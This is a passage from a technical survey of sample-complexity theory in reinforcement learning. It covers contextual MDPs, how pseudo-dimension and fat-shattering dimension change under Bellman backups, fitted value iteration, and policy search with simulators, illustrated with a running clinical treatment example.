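where the loss is an average per step. This holds for any sequence of patients, even one that an adversary chooses, while Levy and Mansour's guarantee is an average over a fixed distribution.

For comparison, suppose that in the same example, with an average loss per step of 0.02, only the rewards depend on the context, and that they are 1-Lipschitz functions of two measurements between 0 and 1. The balls then have a radius of 0.0025, and N is 200² = 40,000. The fat-shattering dimension of the same rewards at the scale Levy and Mansour use is 768,001², or about 5.9 × 10¹¹.

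N is smaller because each estimate holds, up to a small error, for every patient in a ball. A policy can't single out patients whose predictions are unusually wrong, so the accuracy for rewards doesn't need to shrink with |S||A|. For two measurements, the all-scales bound removes this disadvantage of Levy and Mansour's method because fat(γ) grows only like 1/γ².

The comparison reverses if the rewards have more structure than smoothness. With 20 measurements, the covering number N is 200²⁰, or about 10⁴⁶. If the rewards are linear in these measurements, the pseudo-dimension is only 21, which improves Levy and Mansour's bound but leaves N unchanged. Modi and colleagues' lower bound for smooth contextual MDPs is of order N|S||A|/ε². To prove it, they place hard MDPs at contexts too far apart for smoothness to link them, so learning about one doesn't help with the others. To avoid this dependence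 on N, they study a second model, in which each patient's MDP is a weighted average of a few unknown MDPs, with weights given by the context. The required number of episodes is then polynomial in the number of MDPs in the average.

### Counting losses during learning

Levy and Mansour's algorithm does not account for patients' outcomes while it explores. Later work bounds the regret, which is the total reward lost over T episodes compared with the best policy for each patient. If the regret is at most C√T for some number C, the average loss per episode is at most ε after C²/ε² episodes.

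Levy and Mansour (2022), in *Optimism in Face of a Context*, prove a regret bound of order

(H + 1/p_min) H|S|^(3/2) √( |A| T ln(max{|G|, |P|}/δ) )

where G and P are finite classes that contain the true rewards and transitions, and p_min is a lower limit on the probability of reaching each state. This assumption takes the place of the rule for skipping states. Without it, their bound grows like T^(3/4). They also show that any method has a regret of at least order √(TH|S||A| ln|G|/ln|A|) in the worst case, even if the transitions are known.

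Levy, Cassel and colleagues (2022) remove the assumption about p_min in *Eluder-based Regret for Stochastic Contextual MDPs*. Their bound is of order H³√(T|S||A| d_E ln(|F||P|/δ)), where F is now the reward class and d_E is the eluder dimension of the transition class. The eluder dimension measures how many times a model that fits all earlier data can still be wrong about a new input. The average loss reaches ε after about H⁶|S||A| d_E ln(|F||P|/δ)/ε² episodes. In the example, the factor multiplying d_E and the logarithm is 31 million, compared with 7.8 × 10²³ in the last row of the table for the four settings, which also covers unknown, context-dependent transitions. But a finite pseudo-dimension doesn't limit d_E, which can be very large.

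*Offline Oracle-Efficient Learning for Contextual MDPs via Layerwise Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (2024) shows that the regret per episode is at most of order √(H⁸|S|⁴|A|³ × E), where E is the error of the most recent model. This bound does not depend on the eluder dimension. The algorithm refits the model only about H log log T times if it knows the number of episodes T in advance, and about H log T times otherwise. If E falls like d/m after m episodes, the average regret reaches ε after about dH⁸|S|⁴|A|³/ε² episodes. The powers of |S| and |A| are the same as in Levy and Mansour's bound for known, context-independent transitions.

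*Efficient Rate Optimal Regret for Adversarial Contextual MDPs Using Online Function Approximation* (2023) allows an adversary to choose the patients, as Modi and colleagues do, but requires a regression method that works on any sequence of examples. *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* (2026) uses ordinary regression on past data instead. It assumes finite classes that contain the true functions, and fits rewards with least squares and transitions with log loss, which avoids the median problem.

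For finite classes, these bounds depend on ln|F| and ln|P|. The squared-loss bounds from the previous section suggest that a pseudo-dimension can replace ln|F| for the rewards, up to logarithms. Replacing ln|P| for the transitions is harder, because log loss is infinite if the model gives probability 0 to a state that then occurs, and the bounds that use pseudo-dimension or fat-shattering dimension assume losses between 0 and 1.

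## What happens to the dimensions when one value function is built from another?

Levy and Mansour's algorithm fits only immediate rewards and leaves the long-run values to a planner. If there are too many states for a planner, the learner has to fit the long-run values too, and the record of a single visit does not contain them. Value learning therefore constructs its own outcomes. It takes the current estimate f and fits the next estimate to the Bellman backup

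(Tf)(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[ maxₐ′ f(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state. The functions to fit now come from TF, the set of backups of all functions in F. The backup takes a maximum over actions, averages over next states, multiplies by β and adds the reward, and some of these operations can make a simple class complicated.

### Adding the reward

Adding a known reward function changes neither dimension, and multiplying by the discount factor β only replaces fat(γ) with fat(γ/β). If the reward is unknown, however, the learner adds functions from two classes, and the class of sums can have infinite pseudo-dimension even if each original class has pseudo-dimension 1.

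To see this, number the types of patient record 1, 2, 3, … and list all finite sets of types as B₁, B₂, B₃, …. Let cₙ = 1 − 2¹⁻ⁿ, so c₁ = 0, c₂ = 1/2 and c₃ = 3/4. The function fₙ equals cₙ₊₁ on the types in Bₙ and cₙ on all others. No value of fₙ₊₁ is below any value of fₙ, so at every input the later functions are at least as high as the earlier ones. Shattering two inputs would require one function to be higher than another at the first input and lower at the second, which this ordering rules out. The pseudo-dimension is therefore 1.

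The constants −cₙ also have pseudo-dimension 1. But fₙ − cₙ equals 2⁻ⁿ on Bₙ and 0 elsewhere, so the sums shatter every finite set of types when all thresholds are 0. The fat-shattering dimension of the sums is still finite at every scale, because adding each member of a cover of one class to each member of a cover of the other gives a cover of the sums.

### Taking the best action

Let F be a class of functions of state and action with pseudo-dimension d, and let V_f(s) be the largest of the K values f(s, a). V_f(s) is above a threshold exactly when f(s, a) is above it for at least one action. The pattern of highs and lows on n states therefore follows from the pattern of f on nK state-action pairs. By Sauer's lemma there are at most (enK/d)ᵈ such patterns, and shattering n states takes 2ⁿ, so

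n ≤ d log₂(enK/d)

The largest n that satisfies this is about 4.7d for two actions, 9.3d for the 25 dose combinations of the intensive-care model, and 15.3d for a thousand actions.

Many learners fit a separate function for each action. If each of the K classes has pseudo-dimension d, the numbers of patterns multiply and the bound is K times as large, or about 233d for 25 actions. Some of this growth is unavoidable, because the maximum of K lines a + bx can shatter 2K inputs. If the thresholds lie on the curve x², a line can be above them on any run of neighbouring inputs and below them elsewhere, and the inputs where the maximum must exceed its threshold form at most K runs. For linear functions of d ≥ 4 measurements with a constant term, *Fat-Shattering Dimension of k-fold Aggregations* (Attias and Kontorovich, 2021) shows that the dimension of the maximum is of order dK log K at every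 scale.

The logarithm of K is also necessary when all actions share one class. Give each set Bₙ its own treatment n, and let fₙ predict 1 for treatment n on the types in Bₙ and 0 otherwise. Only fₙ ever predicts 1 for treatment n, so the class cannot shatter two inputs and its pseudo-dimension is 1. But the maximum of fₙ over treatments is 1 on Bₙ and 0 elsewhere. With K treatments, these maxima shatter log₂ K types (rounded down) at a margin of 1/2. With unlimited treatments, both dimensions of the class of maxima are infinite. For continuous actions such as doses, Antos, Munos and Szepesvári replace the maximum with a search over a restricted set of policies.

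The pattern count does not carry over directly to the fat-shattering dimension, because a function may be less than γ from its threshold and so count as neither high nor low. Attias and Kontorovich get around this with the completed patterns that Aiyer and colleagues use for covers. If the maximum is at least γ above its threshold, some action's value is too, and if it is at least γ below, all of them are. The maximum of the completed patterns therefore agrees with the true pattern wherever that is high or low. Counting the completions gives

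fat(γ) ≤ 25 D ln²(90 D)

for the maximum, where D is the sum of the K classes' fat-shattering dimensions at the same scale γ.

For 25 treatments with a bounded line each, D = 50 at scales up to 0.2, and the formula gives a bound of about 88,000. The pseudo-dimension argument gives 465, which also bounds fat(γ), so the squared logarithm is probably an artefact of the proof. An earlier paper by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour claimed a bound with a single logarithm of K, but assumed that a class of incomplete patterns can always be completed without raising its VC dimension. Later work found such classes with VC dimension 1 for which every completion has infinite VC dimension. Attias and Kontorovich leave open whether a bound of order dK log K holds for all classes of dimension at most d.

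If we only need to know whether the dimension is finite, a covering argument is simpler. The maximum changes by at most the largest change in any of the K values, so we can combine covers for the actions into a cover of the same radius for the maximum. Aiyer and colleagues conclude that if every action's class has a finite dimension at all scales above γ, so does the class of maxima.

### Averaging over next states

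Let F contain, for each state, the function that is 1 at that state and 0 everywhere else. No function in F equals 1 at two states, so the pseudo-dimension is 1. Suppose that each of these states has only one action, so that the calculation involves no maximum.

For a given m, take m state-action pairs and 2ᵐ next states, and label each next state with a string b of m bits. Pair i leads to state b with probability 2 × 2⁻ᵐ if the i-th bit of b is 1, and with probability 0 otherwise. Half of the strings have a 1 in position i, so the probabilities add up to 1. If f is the function that is 1 only at state b, its average after pair i is the probability of reaching b from pair i. For m = 2, each pair leads to two of the four states with probability 1/2 each:

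| State where f is 1 | Average after pair 1 | Average after pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 11 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All four patterns occur, so with thresholds at 1/4 the averages shatter both pairs at a margin of 1/4. For general m, the function for state b has average 2 × 2⁻ᵐ at the pairs where b has a 1 and 0 at the others, so the averages shatter the m pairs at a margin of 2⁻ᵐ. If an MDP contains such a block for every m, the averages have infinite pseudo-dimension, although F has pseudo-dimension 1.

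The fat-shattering dimension grows slowly as γ shrinks. A shattered set must lie within one block, because each function in F is nonzero in only one block. At scale γ, the block must satisfy 2⁻ᵐ ≥ γ. So for γ up to 1/2, fat(γ) is log₂(1/γ) rounded down, which is 3 at γ = 0.1 and 9 at γ = 0.001.

Averaging over just two next states can have the same effect. Give each record type i in the staircase class a partner type where fₙ is 1 − cₙ. The functions now go down at the partner types as n increases. Turning them upside down there only swaps high and low and gives a staircase again, so the pseudo-dimension is still 1. If a treatment leads to type i or its partner with probability 1/2 each, the average of fₙ is

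1/2 + 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ if type i is in Bₙ, and 1/2 otherwise.

With thresholds at 1/2, the averages shatter every finite set. At γ = 0.001, however, the fat-shattering dimension is at most 3, because shattering four inputs requires eight functions that reach 1/2 + 2γ at the same input, and only the first seven functions ever reach that value.

### Why averaging keeps the fat-shattering dimension finite

If fat(γ) is finite for F at every scale, then F has uniform convergence. So for each γ there is a number k such that, for any distribution over next states, we can choose k states on which the average of every function in F is within γ/2 of its expectation.

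Suppose the averaged functions γ-shatter n state-action pairs. Replacing each pair's next-state distribution with its k states changes every value by at most γ/2, so the pairs are still shattered at a margin of γ/2. This gives 2ⁿ functions, any two of which differ by at least γ on at least one state-action pair.

Next, we cover F on the kn chosen states so that each function has a member of the cover within γ/4 of it at all of these states. Two functions matched to the same member differ by at most γ/2 at each state, and therefore in each average, so the cover needs at least 2ⁿ members. But the logarithm of its size grows only like log²(kn), so n cannot be arbitrarily large. *From learnable objects to learnable random objects* uses the same replacement by a finite sample in one of its proofs. It credits Ben Yaacov with the result that the dimension stays finite, proved in 2009 for a problem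 in mathematical logic.

The paper also has a proof that gives better numbers, using Rademacher complexity R, which measures how well a class fits random signs on average. If one next state is drawn for each pair, the best function in F for that draw fits the signs at least as well as any function chosen before the draw. The largest expected fit is therefore at most the expected largest fit, so averaging over next states cannot increase R.

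For a class with pseudo-dimension d, chaining gives R ≤ C√(d/n) for some constant C, and the same bound now holds for the averages. The inequality fat(γ) ≤ 4nR²/γ² from the lower bound for uniform convergence then gives

fat(γ) ≤ 4C²d/γ²

for the averaged class. Uniform convergence of the averages also takes only on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, as it did before averaging. So although the pseudo-dimension can become infinite, the sample bound derived from it survives.

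Some MDPs also keep the pseudo-dimension finite. In a low-rank MDP, the transition probabilities have the form P(s′|s, a) = φ(s, a)·ψ(s′), where φ and ψ are vectors with D entries. The average of any function over next states is then a weighted sum of the D entries of φ. If the reward is also a weighted sum of these entries, TF has pseudo-dimension at most D for any class F. The blocks in the example cannot be written in this form for any fixed D, because the m pairs in block m need m entries.

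### Fitted value iteration

Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, combine the backup with regression for problems with infinitely many states. They assume a simulator that can generate a next state and a reward for any state and action. Here F contains functions of the state alone, and the method starts from some V₀ in F. Round k works as follows:

1. Draw N states from a fixed distribution μ.
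2. For each state and each of the K actions, simulate M next steps.
3. For each action, average the M values of r + βVₖ(s′). The largest of the K averages is the target for that state.
4. Choose as Vₖ₊₁ the function in F with the smallest average of |V(s) − target|ᵖ.

After the last round, the clinic picks the action with the best simulated backup of the final function.

Step 3 needs several next states per action for two reasons. The expected maximum of noisy estimates is too high. For example, if each of two treatments succeeds half of the time, the best expected score is 0.5, but the better of two single outcomes averages 0.75. And for p = 1, which is absolute loss, a fit to single outcomes would approach a median instead of the mean. Averaging before the regression removes most of the noise and so solves both problems. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound,

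M ≥ ln(2NK/δ)/(2t²)

is enough for all targets to be within t of their true values, if r + βVₖ lies in [0,1]. With N = 1,000, K = 2, t = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, M is 565, so each round takes 1.13 million simulated steps.

Haussler's bound uses the pseudo-dimension of F to limit its covering number, and uniform convergence then gives N. The loss in step 4 is a p-th power, so an error of ε in the p-norm (the p-th root of the average p-th power) corresponds to an average loss of εᵖ. The sufficient number of states therefore grows like 1/ε²ᵖ, which matches the earlier 1/ε² for absolute loss and 1/ε⁴ for squared loss. The paper also analyses a version that reuses the same simulated steps in every round. The targets then depend on the sample through Vₖ, so the guarantee has to hold for all possible targets at once.

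### How errors build up over the rounds

Each round adds an error eₖ = Vₖ₊₁ − TVₖ. The next backup multiplies this error by β and averages it over next states. After j more rounds, it has the weight βʲ and affects a state through the states that patients reach from it j steps later. The weights add up to at most 1/(1 − β), and choosing actions by an inaccurate value function can cost another factor of 2β/(1 − β). After many rounds, the loss in value is therefore at most about

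(2β/(1 − β)²) × C^(1/p) × (largest error of any round, in the p-norm under μ)

For β = 0.9 the first factor is 180, and for β = 0.99 it is 19,800. If C = 1, keeping the loss below 10% of the range of values at β = 0.99 requires an error below about 5 × 10⁻⁶ in each round. With absolute loss, this takes about 40 billion states per unit of pseudo-dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The concentrability coefficient C compares the states that patients reach with the states in the sample. In its simplest form, it is the largest ratio of the probability of reaching a state to that state's probability under μ, over all states, policies and numbers of steps. Munos and Szepesvári use a discounted average of such ratios, which gives less weight to the distant future. C can be infinite. *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensions* points out that a related condition rules out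 nearly all MDPs with deterministic transitions, because a patient's next state then has probability 1 and μ would have to give every reachable state a substantial probability.

A larger p reduces the factor C^(1/p) but not the effect of C on the sample size N. To offset C^(1/p), the error has to be smaller by the same factor, and because N is proportional to 1/ε²ᵖ, this multiplies N by C² for every p. When the fast rate for squared loss applies, N is proportional to d/ε², so offsetting √C multiplies N only by C. For this reason, *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) derives sample sizes for squared loss that grow only linearly with C.

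### When F is closed under the backup

More data cannot remove all of the error eₖ if TVₖ lies outside F. Munos and Szepesvári measure the remaining error by the inherent Bellman residual, the largest distance from a backup Tf, with f in F, to the nearest function in F. If the residual is 0.001 of the range and β = 0.99, the bound on the loss is 19.8 times the range, which guarantees nothing. If Tf is in F for every f in F, the class F is called Bellman complete and the residual is 0.

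Repeated regression can diverge even with infinite data and a class F that contains the true value function. Jiang and Xie cite Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, who showed this in 1996 for a linear class with a single weight. In one example, state A leads to state B, B leads to itself, and all rewards are 0, so the true value is 0 in both states. F contains the functions that equal θ at A and 2θ at B, for every number θ, so it includes the true value function at θ = 0.

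Both states have the target 2βθ. If half of the data comes from each state, least squares chooses

θ′ = (2βθ + 2 × 2βθ)/(1² + 2²) = 1.2βθ

For β = 0.99, θ grows by 18.8% in each round under squared loss, so a starting value of 0.01 reaches about 1.8 after 30 rounds. Absolute loss converges here because minimizing it gives θ′ = βθ. But if 70% of the data comes from A, minimizing it gives θ′ = 2βθ, which diverges faster than squared loss. The pseudo-dimension is 1, so the class is as easy to learn as the constant functions, and the failure has nothing to do with sample size.

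In ordinary regression, adding functions to F never moves the best fit further from the target. Jiang and Xie point out that adding functions can, however, break completeness. In the example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete, and adding the other functions makes it incomplete. The class of all functions is complete again, but too large to learn.

A learner could try to make F complete by adding backups to it. If the true MDP is one of L known candidates, Jiang and Xie's construction adds the backup of every function under every candidate, and repeats this for about as many rounds as there are steps. Each round multiplies the size of the class by at most L + 1. With 1,000 functions, 1,000 candidates and five rounds, ln|F| rises from 6.9 to 41, so the learner needs a sample about six times as large.

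A complete class F contains all of its own backups, so its pseudo-dimension is at least that of TF. If the MDP in the averaging example contains a block for every m, any complete class that includes the functions for single states has infinite pseudo-dimension, which makes bounds based on the pseudo-dimension vacuous. The fat-shattering dimension, however, is still finite after one round of backups.

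### One next state per patient

A clinic's past records contain only one next state for each patient and treatment. Fitted Q-iteration, which Chen and Jiang describe, can learn from such data. In each round, it uses the patient's record and treatment (s, a) as the input and r + β maxₐ′ fₖ(s′, a′) as the outcome, and fits fₖ₊₁ by least squares. For any fixed fₖ, the mean outcome given (s, a) is Tfₖ(s, a), because T takes the maximum inside the average over next states. The mean is also what minimizes expected squared loss.

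Each round uses the same records, so the bound has to hold for every combination of an old estimate f and a new estimate g in F. The loss (g(s, a) − r − β maxₐ′ f(s′, a′))² changes little if g changes little at the observed pairs and f changes little at the observed next states. Covers of F and of its maxima therefore give a cover of the losses, and the relevant dimensions are d and d log K. The averaged functions do not enter this count and matter only because F has to contain them, at least approximately, for each regression to succeed.

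A method without rounds would look for a function with f = Tf by minimising the squared difference between f and its own target, r + β maxₐ′ f(s′, a′). But Chen and Jiang show that, even with infinite data, the average loss exceeds the squared Bellman error, the average of (f − Tf)², by β² times the average variance of maxₐ′ f(s′, a′) given the current state and action. Suppose a treatment leads to a good or a bad record with equal probability, and the correct values of these records are 1 and 0. The variance adds β²/4 to the loss of the correct value function but nothing to the loss of a function that gives both records the same value.

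If two next states s′ and s″ are drawn independently from the same state and action, the product of the two differences between f and its target has the desired expectation, (f − Tf)². A simulator can supply the second state, but a clinic cannot give the same patient the same treatment twice from the same starting point. In *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration*, Antos, Szepesvari and Munos need only one next state, because they estimate the variance term with a second regression and subtract it. This works if the function class for the second regression contains the backups Tf, so using F as that class brings back the completeness condition.

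*Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Jin and Li, 2021) compares data with one next state per example to data with two, using Rademacher complexity instead of a dimension. With two next states, minimising the estimated Bellman error gives a function whose error exceeds that of the best function in F by at most the Rademacher complexity of F, up to constants and a sampling term. This requires almost no assumptions about F. With one next state, no method can guarantee a small excess error in general unless the number of samples grows polynomially with the number of states. If F is complete, fitted Q-iteration and a method that subtracts the variance term again have bounds in terms of Rademacher complexity.

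Rademacher complexity suits backups because averaging cannot increase it, and it also applies to kernel classes. To get fast rates, Duan and colleagues compute it only over the functions with small error. This works for the same reason as the variance argument for squared loss.

### Dependent visits and greedy choices

Antos and colleagues also drop the assumption that the examples are independent. Their data come from a single long trajectory, such as one patient's successive visits. Neighbouring visits are dependent, but if the influence of the past fades over time, visits far apart are nearly independent. The number of samples their bound requires depends on how quickly this influence fades (the mixing rate), the smoothness of the MDP and the capacity of F.

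Antos and colleagues use policy iteration, which evaluates the greedy policy for the previous estimate, the one that always picks the action with the highest predicted value. The target is then f(s′, π(s′)), where π is greedy for an older function. A small change in the estimates can switch the greedy action, even though it changes the maximum only slightly. They therefore need both the pseudo-dimension and the VC dimension of the sets of states where one function in the class is at least as large as another.

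The staircase functions show that the pseudo-dimension cannot replace this measure. Suppose there are two treatments. For the first, let fₙ predict cₙ₊₁ on the types in Bₙ and cₙ on all other types. For the second, let fₙ predict the midpoint of cₙ and cₙ₊₁ on every type. The functions still form a staircase, so their pseudo-dimension is 1, and so is that of their maxima over the two treatments. But the greedy policy for fₙ gives the first treatment to exactly the types in Bₙ. The greedy policies can therefore assign the two treatments to any finite set of types in every possible way, so their VC dimension is infinite. The predicted values of the two treatments differ by only 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹, so for most n it hardly matters which one the clinic picks at a single visit.

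## Is a simple policy class enough when a policy runs for many steps?

Value learning fits a value function and then derives the treatments from it. A clinic with a simulator can also search for a policy directly. It chooses a class Π of policies, runs them on simulated patients, and keeps the one with the highest average return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards. This takes no Bellman backups, so no function class has to be closed under them. But the sample bounds depend on the class of returns that the policies produce, which can be much richer than Π.

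### The same random numbers for every policy

A simulator is a program that computes the next state from a state, an action and some random numbers. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013; first appeared in 2000) draws all the random numbers in advance. A scenario x consists of a start state and enough random numbers for H steps, where H is so large that rewards after step H hardly matter. A scenario fixes all the randomness in a run, so each policy π has a definite return R_π(x). The method draws n scenarios and picks the policy with the highest average return on them.

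This is ERM with scenarios as inputs. For 1,000 policies with returns in [0,1], the bound for a finite class shows that 2,120 scenarios are enough to find a policy whose expected return is within 0.1 of the best. Simulating new patients for each policy would take 2.1 million patients. Fixing the random numbers also makes the average return a deterministic function of the policy's parameters, so the clinic can maximise it with standard methods such as gradient ascent.

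If Π is infinite, the pseudo-dimension of the class of returns R_π replaces the logarithm of the number of policies. How large is this pseudo-dimension when Π is simple?

### Policies that choose between two actions

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999), in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, answer this question for two actions, such as giving a drug or waiting. They simulate trees instead of single runs. Each state in a tree branches to one simulated next state for each action. Every policy follows one path through the tree, so a single tree gives a return for every policy in Π.

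Let d be the VC dimension of Π. Two policies can have different returns on a tree only if they choose different actions somewhere in it. A tree of depth H has fewer than 2ᴴ states at which a policy must choose, so m trees have fewer than m2ᴴ. By Sauer's lemma, Π produces at most (em2ᴴ/d)ᵈ patterns of actions on them. Shattering m trees takes 2ᵐ patterns, so

m ≤ d (H + log₂(em/d))

For d = 10 and H = 20, the pseudo-dimension of the returns is at most 261. It grows only in proportion to the horizon and does not depend on the number of states or the complexity of the transitions.

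The argument also covers policies that choose actions at random. Kearns and colleagues attach a random number between 0 and 1 to every state. If a policy gives the drug with probability 0.7, it now does so whenever this number is at most 0.7. The resulting rules are deterministic, and their VC dimension is the pseudo-dimension of the functions that map each state to the probability of giving the drug.

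The same count limits programs that repeatedly read their own output. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, study functions that read a string of bits and append one more bit, repeated H times. If the one-step class has VC dimension d, the class that maps the input to the final bit has VC dimension at most of order dH. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs classes that need this linear growth in H, and Hanneke and colleagues show that essentially every growth rate between constant and linear occurs. For threshold rules with d weights, *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions* (2026) proves that the dimension rises from d to order d² once H is at least d². In all these results, a finite one-step dimension stays finite after H steps. Hanneke and colleagues leave out infinite alphabets,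 so their results don't cover states made of real numbers.

### The size of each tree

Even with a bound on the number of trees, the number of simulator calls can still be large. A full tree of depth 20 takes about 2.1 million calls. Kearns and colleagues suggest building only the branches that a search visits, so each additional policy takes at most H calls per tree. Kakade later replaced the exponential dependence on the horizon with a polynomial one, but with more restricted guarantees.

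*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of the tree the policies in Π can reach. Its measure, the spanning capacity, is the largest number of state-action pairs that these policies can reach at any one step in any deterministic MDP. Suppose each policy gives the drug in one particular state and waits everywhere else. Together, such policies can produce only h + 1 different sequences of actions in the first h steps, so they can reach at most 230 branches of a tree of depth 20.

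Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that order H × C × d/ε² simulator calls are enough, up to logarithms, where H is the horizon, C is the spanning capacity and d is the VC dimension of the policy class. With more than two actions, a generalisation of the VC dimension replaces d. At least order (C + d/H)/ε² calls are necessary, and Li leaves open whether C and d must be multiplied. For linear policies, C is exponential in the horizon, although the VC dimension is about the number of features.

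Fixing the random numbers does not avoid this problem. A scenario represents a whole tree compactly, but if the simulator is a black box, the clinic still has to run policies through it to find the best one. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that this search can remain intractable even if Π contains an optimal policy and the learner can restart the simulator from any state it has already seen. With the same kind of simulator, value-based learning is tractable if the function class contains the true value function.

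### Infinitely many actions

With infinitely many actions, such as doses, the tree has infinitely many branches and the counting argument fails. Ng and Jordan show that problems can arise even with policies that each always take one fixed action, a class that has pseudo-dimension 1 when the actions are real numbers.

In their example, every action leads to a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward −1, each with probability 1/2. The simulator draws a number p between 0 and 1, and action i leads to the bad state if p lies in the set Uᵢ. The sets U₁, U₂, … are all the finite unions of intervals with rational endpoints and total length 1/2. For any n values of p, one of these sets contains none of them. The policy that always takes the corresponding action has an average return of 1 on those n scenarios, while its true value is 0.

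All the policies are equally good here, so the clinic loses nothing whichever one it picks. A simulator that used the rule "bad if p ≤ 1/2" for every action would remove the problem. But the example shows that the richness of the returns depends on how the simulator uses its random numbers, as well as on the policies and the MDP.

Ng and Jordan therefore place their conditions on the one-step map, which takes a state s and the simulator's random number p and gives the next state under policy π. Suppose a state consists of D numbers in [0,1]. For each of these numbers, the functions that give its next value, one function per policy, must form a class with pseudo-dimension at most d. The one-step maps must also be B-Lipschitz in s and p, and the reward must be Lipschitz in the state. A number of scenarios polynomial in d, D, 1/ε, 1/(1 − β) and ln B, among other quantities, then suffices.

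The proof covers the one-step maps and replaces each map with a nearby member of the cover. Each later step can multiply the resulting error by B, so for B = 2 and H = 20 the cover must be about a million times finer than for one step. The finer scale adds only 20 × ln 2 × d, or about 14d, to Haussler's bound on the logarithm of the cover's size. With a cover for each of the H steps, the total logarithm is of order dDH² ln B, up to logarithmic factors. If the pseudo-dimension were infinite and fat(γ) = 1/γ, the same argument would use the fat-shattering dimension at a scale a million times smaller, where it is a million times larger.

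Ng and Jordan tested the method on a simulated bicycle that had to reach a goal one kilometre away. The policy had two sets of 15 weights, one for the torque on the handlebars and one for the rider's lean. With only 30 scenarios of 500 steps each, all ten trained policies reached the goal, and the longest of 500 test rides was about 1.07 km. Earlier work on the same simulator had reported rides of about 7 km.

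### Counting arithmetic operations

Bartlett and Tewari replace the Lipschitz condition with a limit on computation. This covers simple cases that Ng and Jordan's theorem leaves out, such as linear dynamics with unbounded actions. They assume that a policy has d real parameters and that computing its action, the next state and the reward takes at most τ steps each, where a step is an addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or comparison.

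1. Over H time steps, the actions and next states take at most 2τH operations.
2. The H + 1 rewards take at most τ(H + 1).
3. The discounted sum takes 2H, because it can be written as ρ₀ + β(ρ₁ + β(ρ₂ + …)), where ρₜ is the reward at time t.

The total is at most 6τH. Comparing the return with a threshold takes one more operation and gives a yes/no function, whose VC dimension is the pseudo-dimension of the returns. For yes/no functions with d parameters and at most t operations, the VC dimension is at most 4d(t + 2). Setting t = 6τH + 1 gives

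Pdim ≤ 4d(6τH + 3)

The bound on the VC dimension comes from counting sign patterns, as it does for neural networks. A program with t operations has fewer than 2ᵗ possible branch points, and each comparison tests polynomials in the parameters of degree at most about 2ᵗ. By Warren's theorem, there are then at most about (m4ᵗ/d)ᵈ patterns on m scenarios, ignoring constants, so a shattered set has size at most of order dt.

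For rewards in [0,1], uniform convergence then gives estimates within ε of the true values for all policies, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n > 256/((1 − β)²ε²) × ( ln(8/δ) + 8d(6τH + 3) ln(64e/((1 − β)ε)) )

By the usual empirical risk minimization argument, the chosen policy's value is then at most 2ε below that of the best policy in Π. The state space affects the bound only through τ.

Suppose each policy has 20 parameters, τ = 100 and β = 0.9, and the clinic accepts a loss of 1, which is 10% of the largest possible return. Then ε = 0.5 and H = 36. The pseudo-dimension bound is about 1.7 million, and at δ = 0.05 the formula requires about 2.9 trillion scenarios. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, there are at most 2⁶⁴⁰ policies, and the bound for a finite class gives about 89,000 scenarios (ignoring the rewards after step H).

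### Two steps turn small spikes into arbitrary sets

Both theorems assume more than a simple policy class. Bartlett and Tewari use two examples to prove that some extra assumption is necessary. In both examples, the state s is a number between −1 and 1, the reward is s, and an action a moves the state to s + a, clipped to the same range. A policy that takes the action f(s) − s moves the state from s to f(s), so running it for many steps applies f repeatedly.

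The first example uses a small number η, such as 0.01, and any finite set T of numbers between η and 1. The function f_T is −1 for negative inputs and 0 at 0. For positive inputs it equals −η/|T|, except for a narrow spike at each point of T that rises to 0. So for positive s, f_T(s) is 0 if s is in T and slightly negative otherwise.

The next step magnifies this tiny difference, because f_T maps 0 to 0 and every negative number to −1. The table uses T = {0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8}, η = 0.01 and β = 0.9.

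| Start state | After one step | After two steps and later | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (in T) | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 (not in T) | −0.0025 | −1 | −7.85 |

The spikes get lower as T grows, so the total variation of f_T is at most 1 + 3η for every T. By the formula for functions of bounded variation, fat(γ) is finite at every scale. Any two functions in the class differ by at most η everywhere, so fat(γ) is 0 for γ above η/2. But after two steps the class contains the indicator function of every finite set, shifted down by 1. The returns therefore shatter every finite set of start states at a margin of about 4. Here f takes its own output as input, whereas a single Bellman backup only averages f over next states.

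This reduces the clinic's reward even if it knows the simulator exactly and lacks only the distribution of start states. Suppose someone picks N start states at random between η and 1, and patients begin at each of them equally often. The best policy has all N points in T. After n samples the clinic has seen at most n of them. Any finite set it chooses has probability 0 of containing an unseen point, because the points were drawn at random from an interval. At least a fraction 1 − n/N of patients therefore ends up at −1 instead of 0.

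The loss for each of them begins at the second step and adds up to β² + β³ + … = β²/(1 − β), which is 8.1 at β = 0.9. With n = 1,000 and N = 100,000, the average loss is at least about 8.0. A larger sample does not help in the worst case, because N can always be made larger too. Bartlett and Tewari proved that for every n and every method of choosing a policy, some start distribution gives an expected regret of at least β²/(1 − β) − 2η. The bad distribution depends on n, because the clinic would eventually see every state in any fixed set of N start states.

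The function f_T has slope at most 1 except at its jump at 0, so a single jump is enough for the guarantee in Ng and Jordan's theorem to fail. Bartlett and Tewari's own theorem does not apply because each point of T is a parameter, and T can have any number of points. If T could have at most k points, the returns would shatter k start states at a margin of 4, but no more.

### A class of pseudo-dimension 1

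The problem can occur even when the pseudo-dimension is finite, unlike that of the spiked functions. The second example shows this with a policy that writes a code for T into the state.

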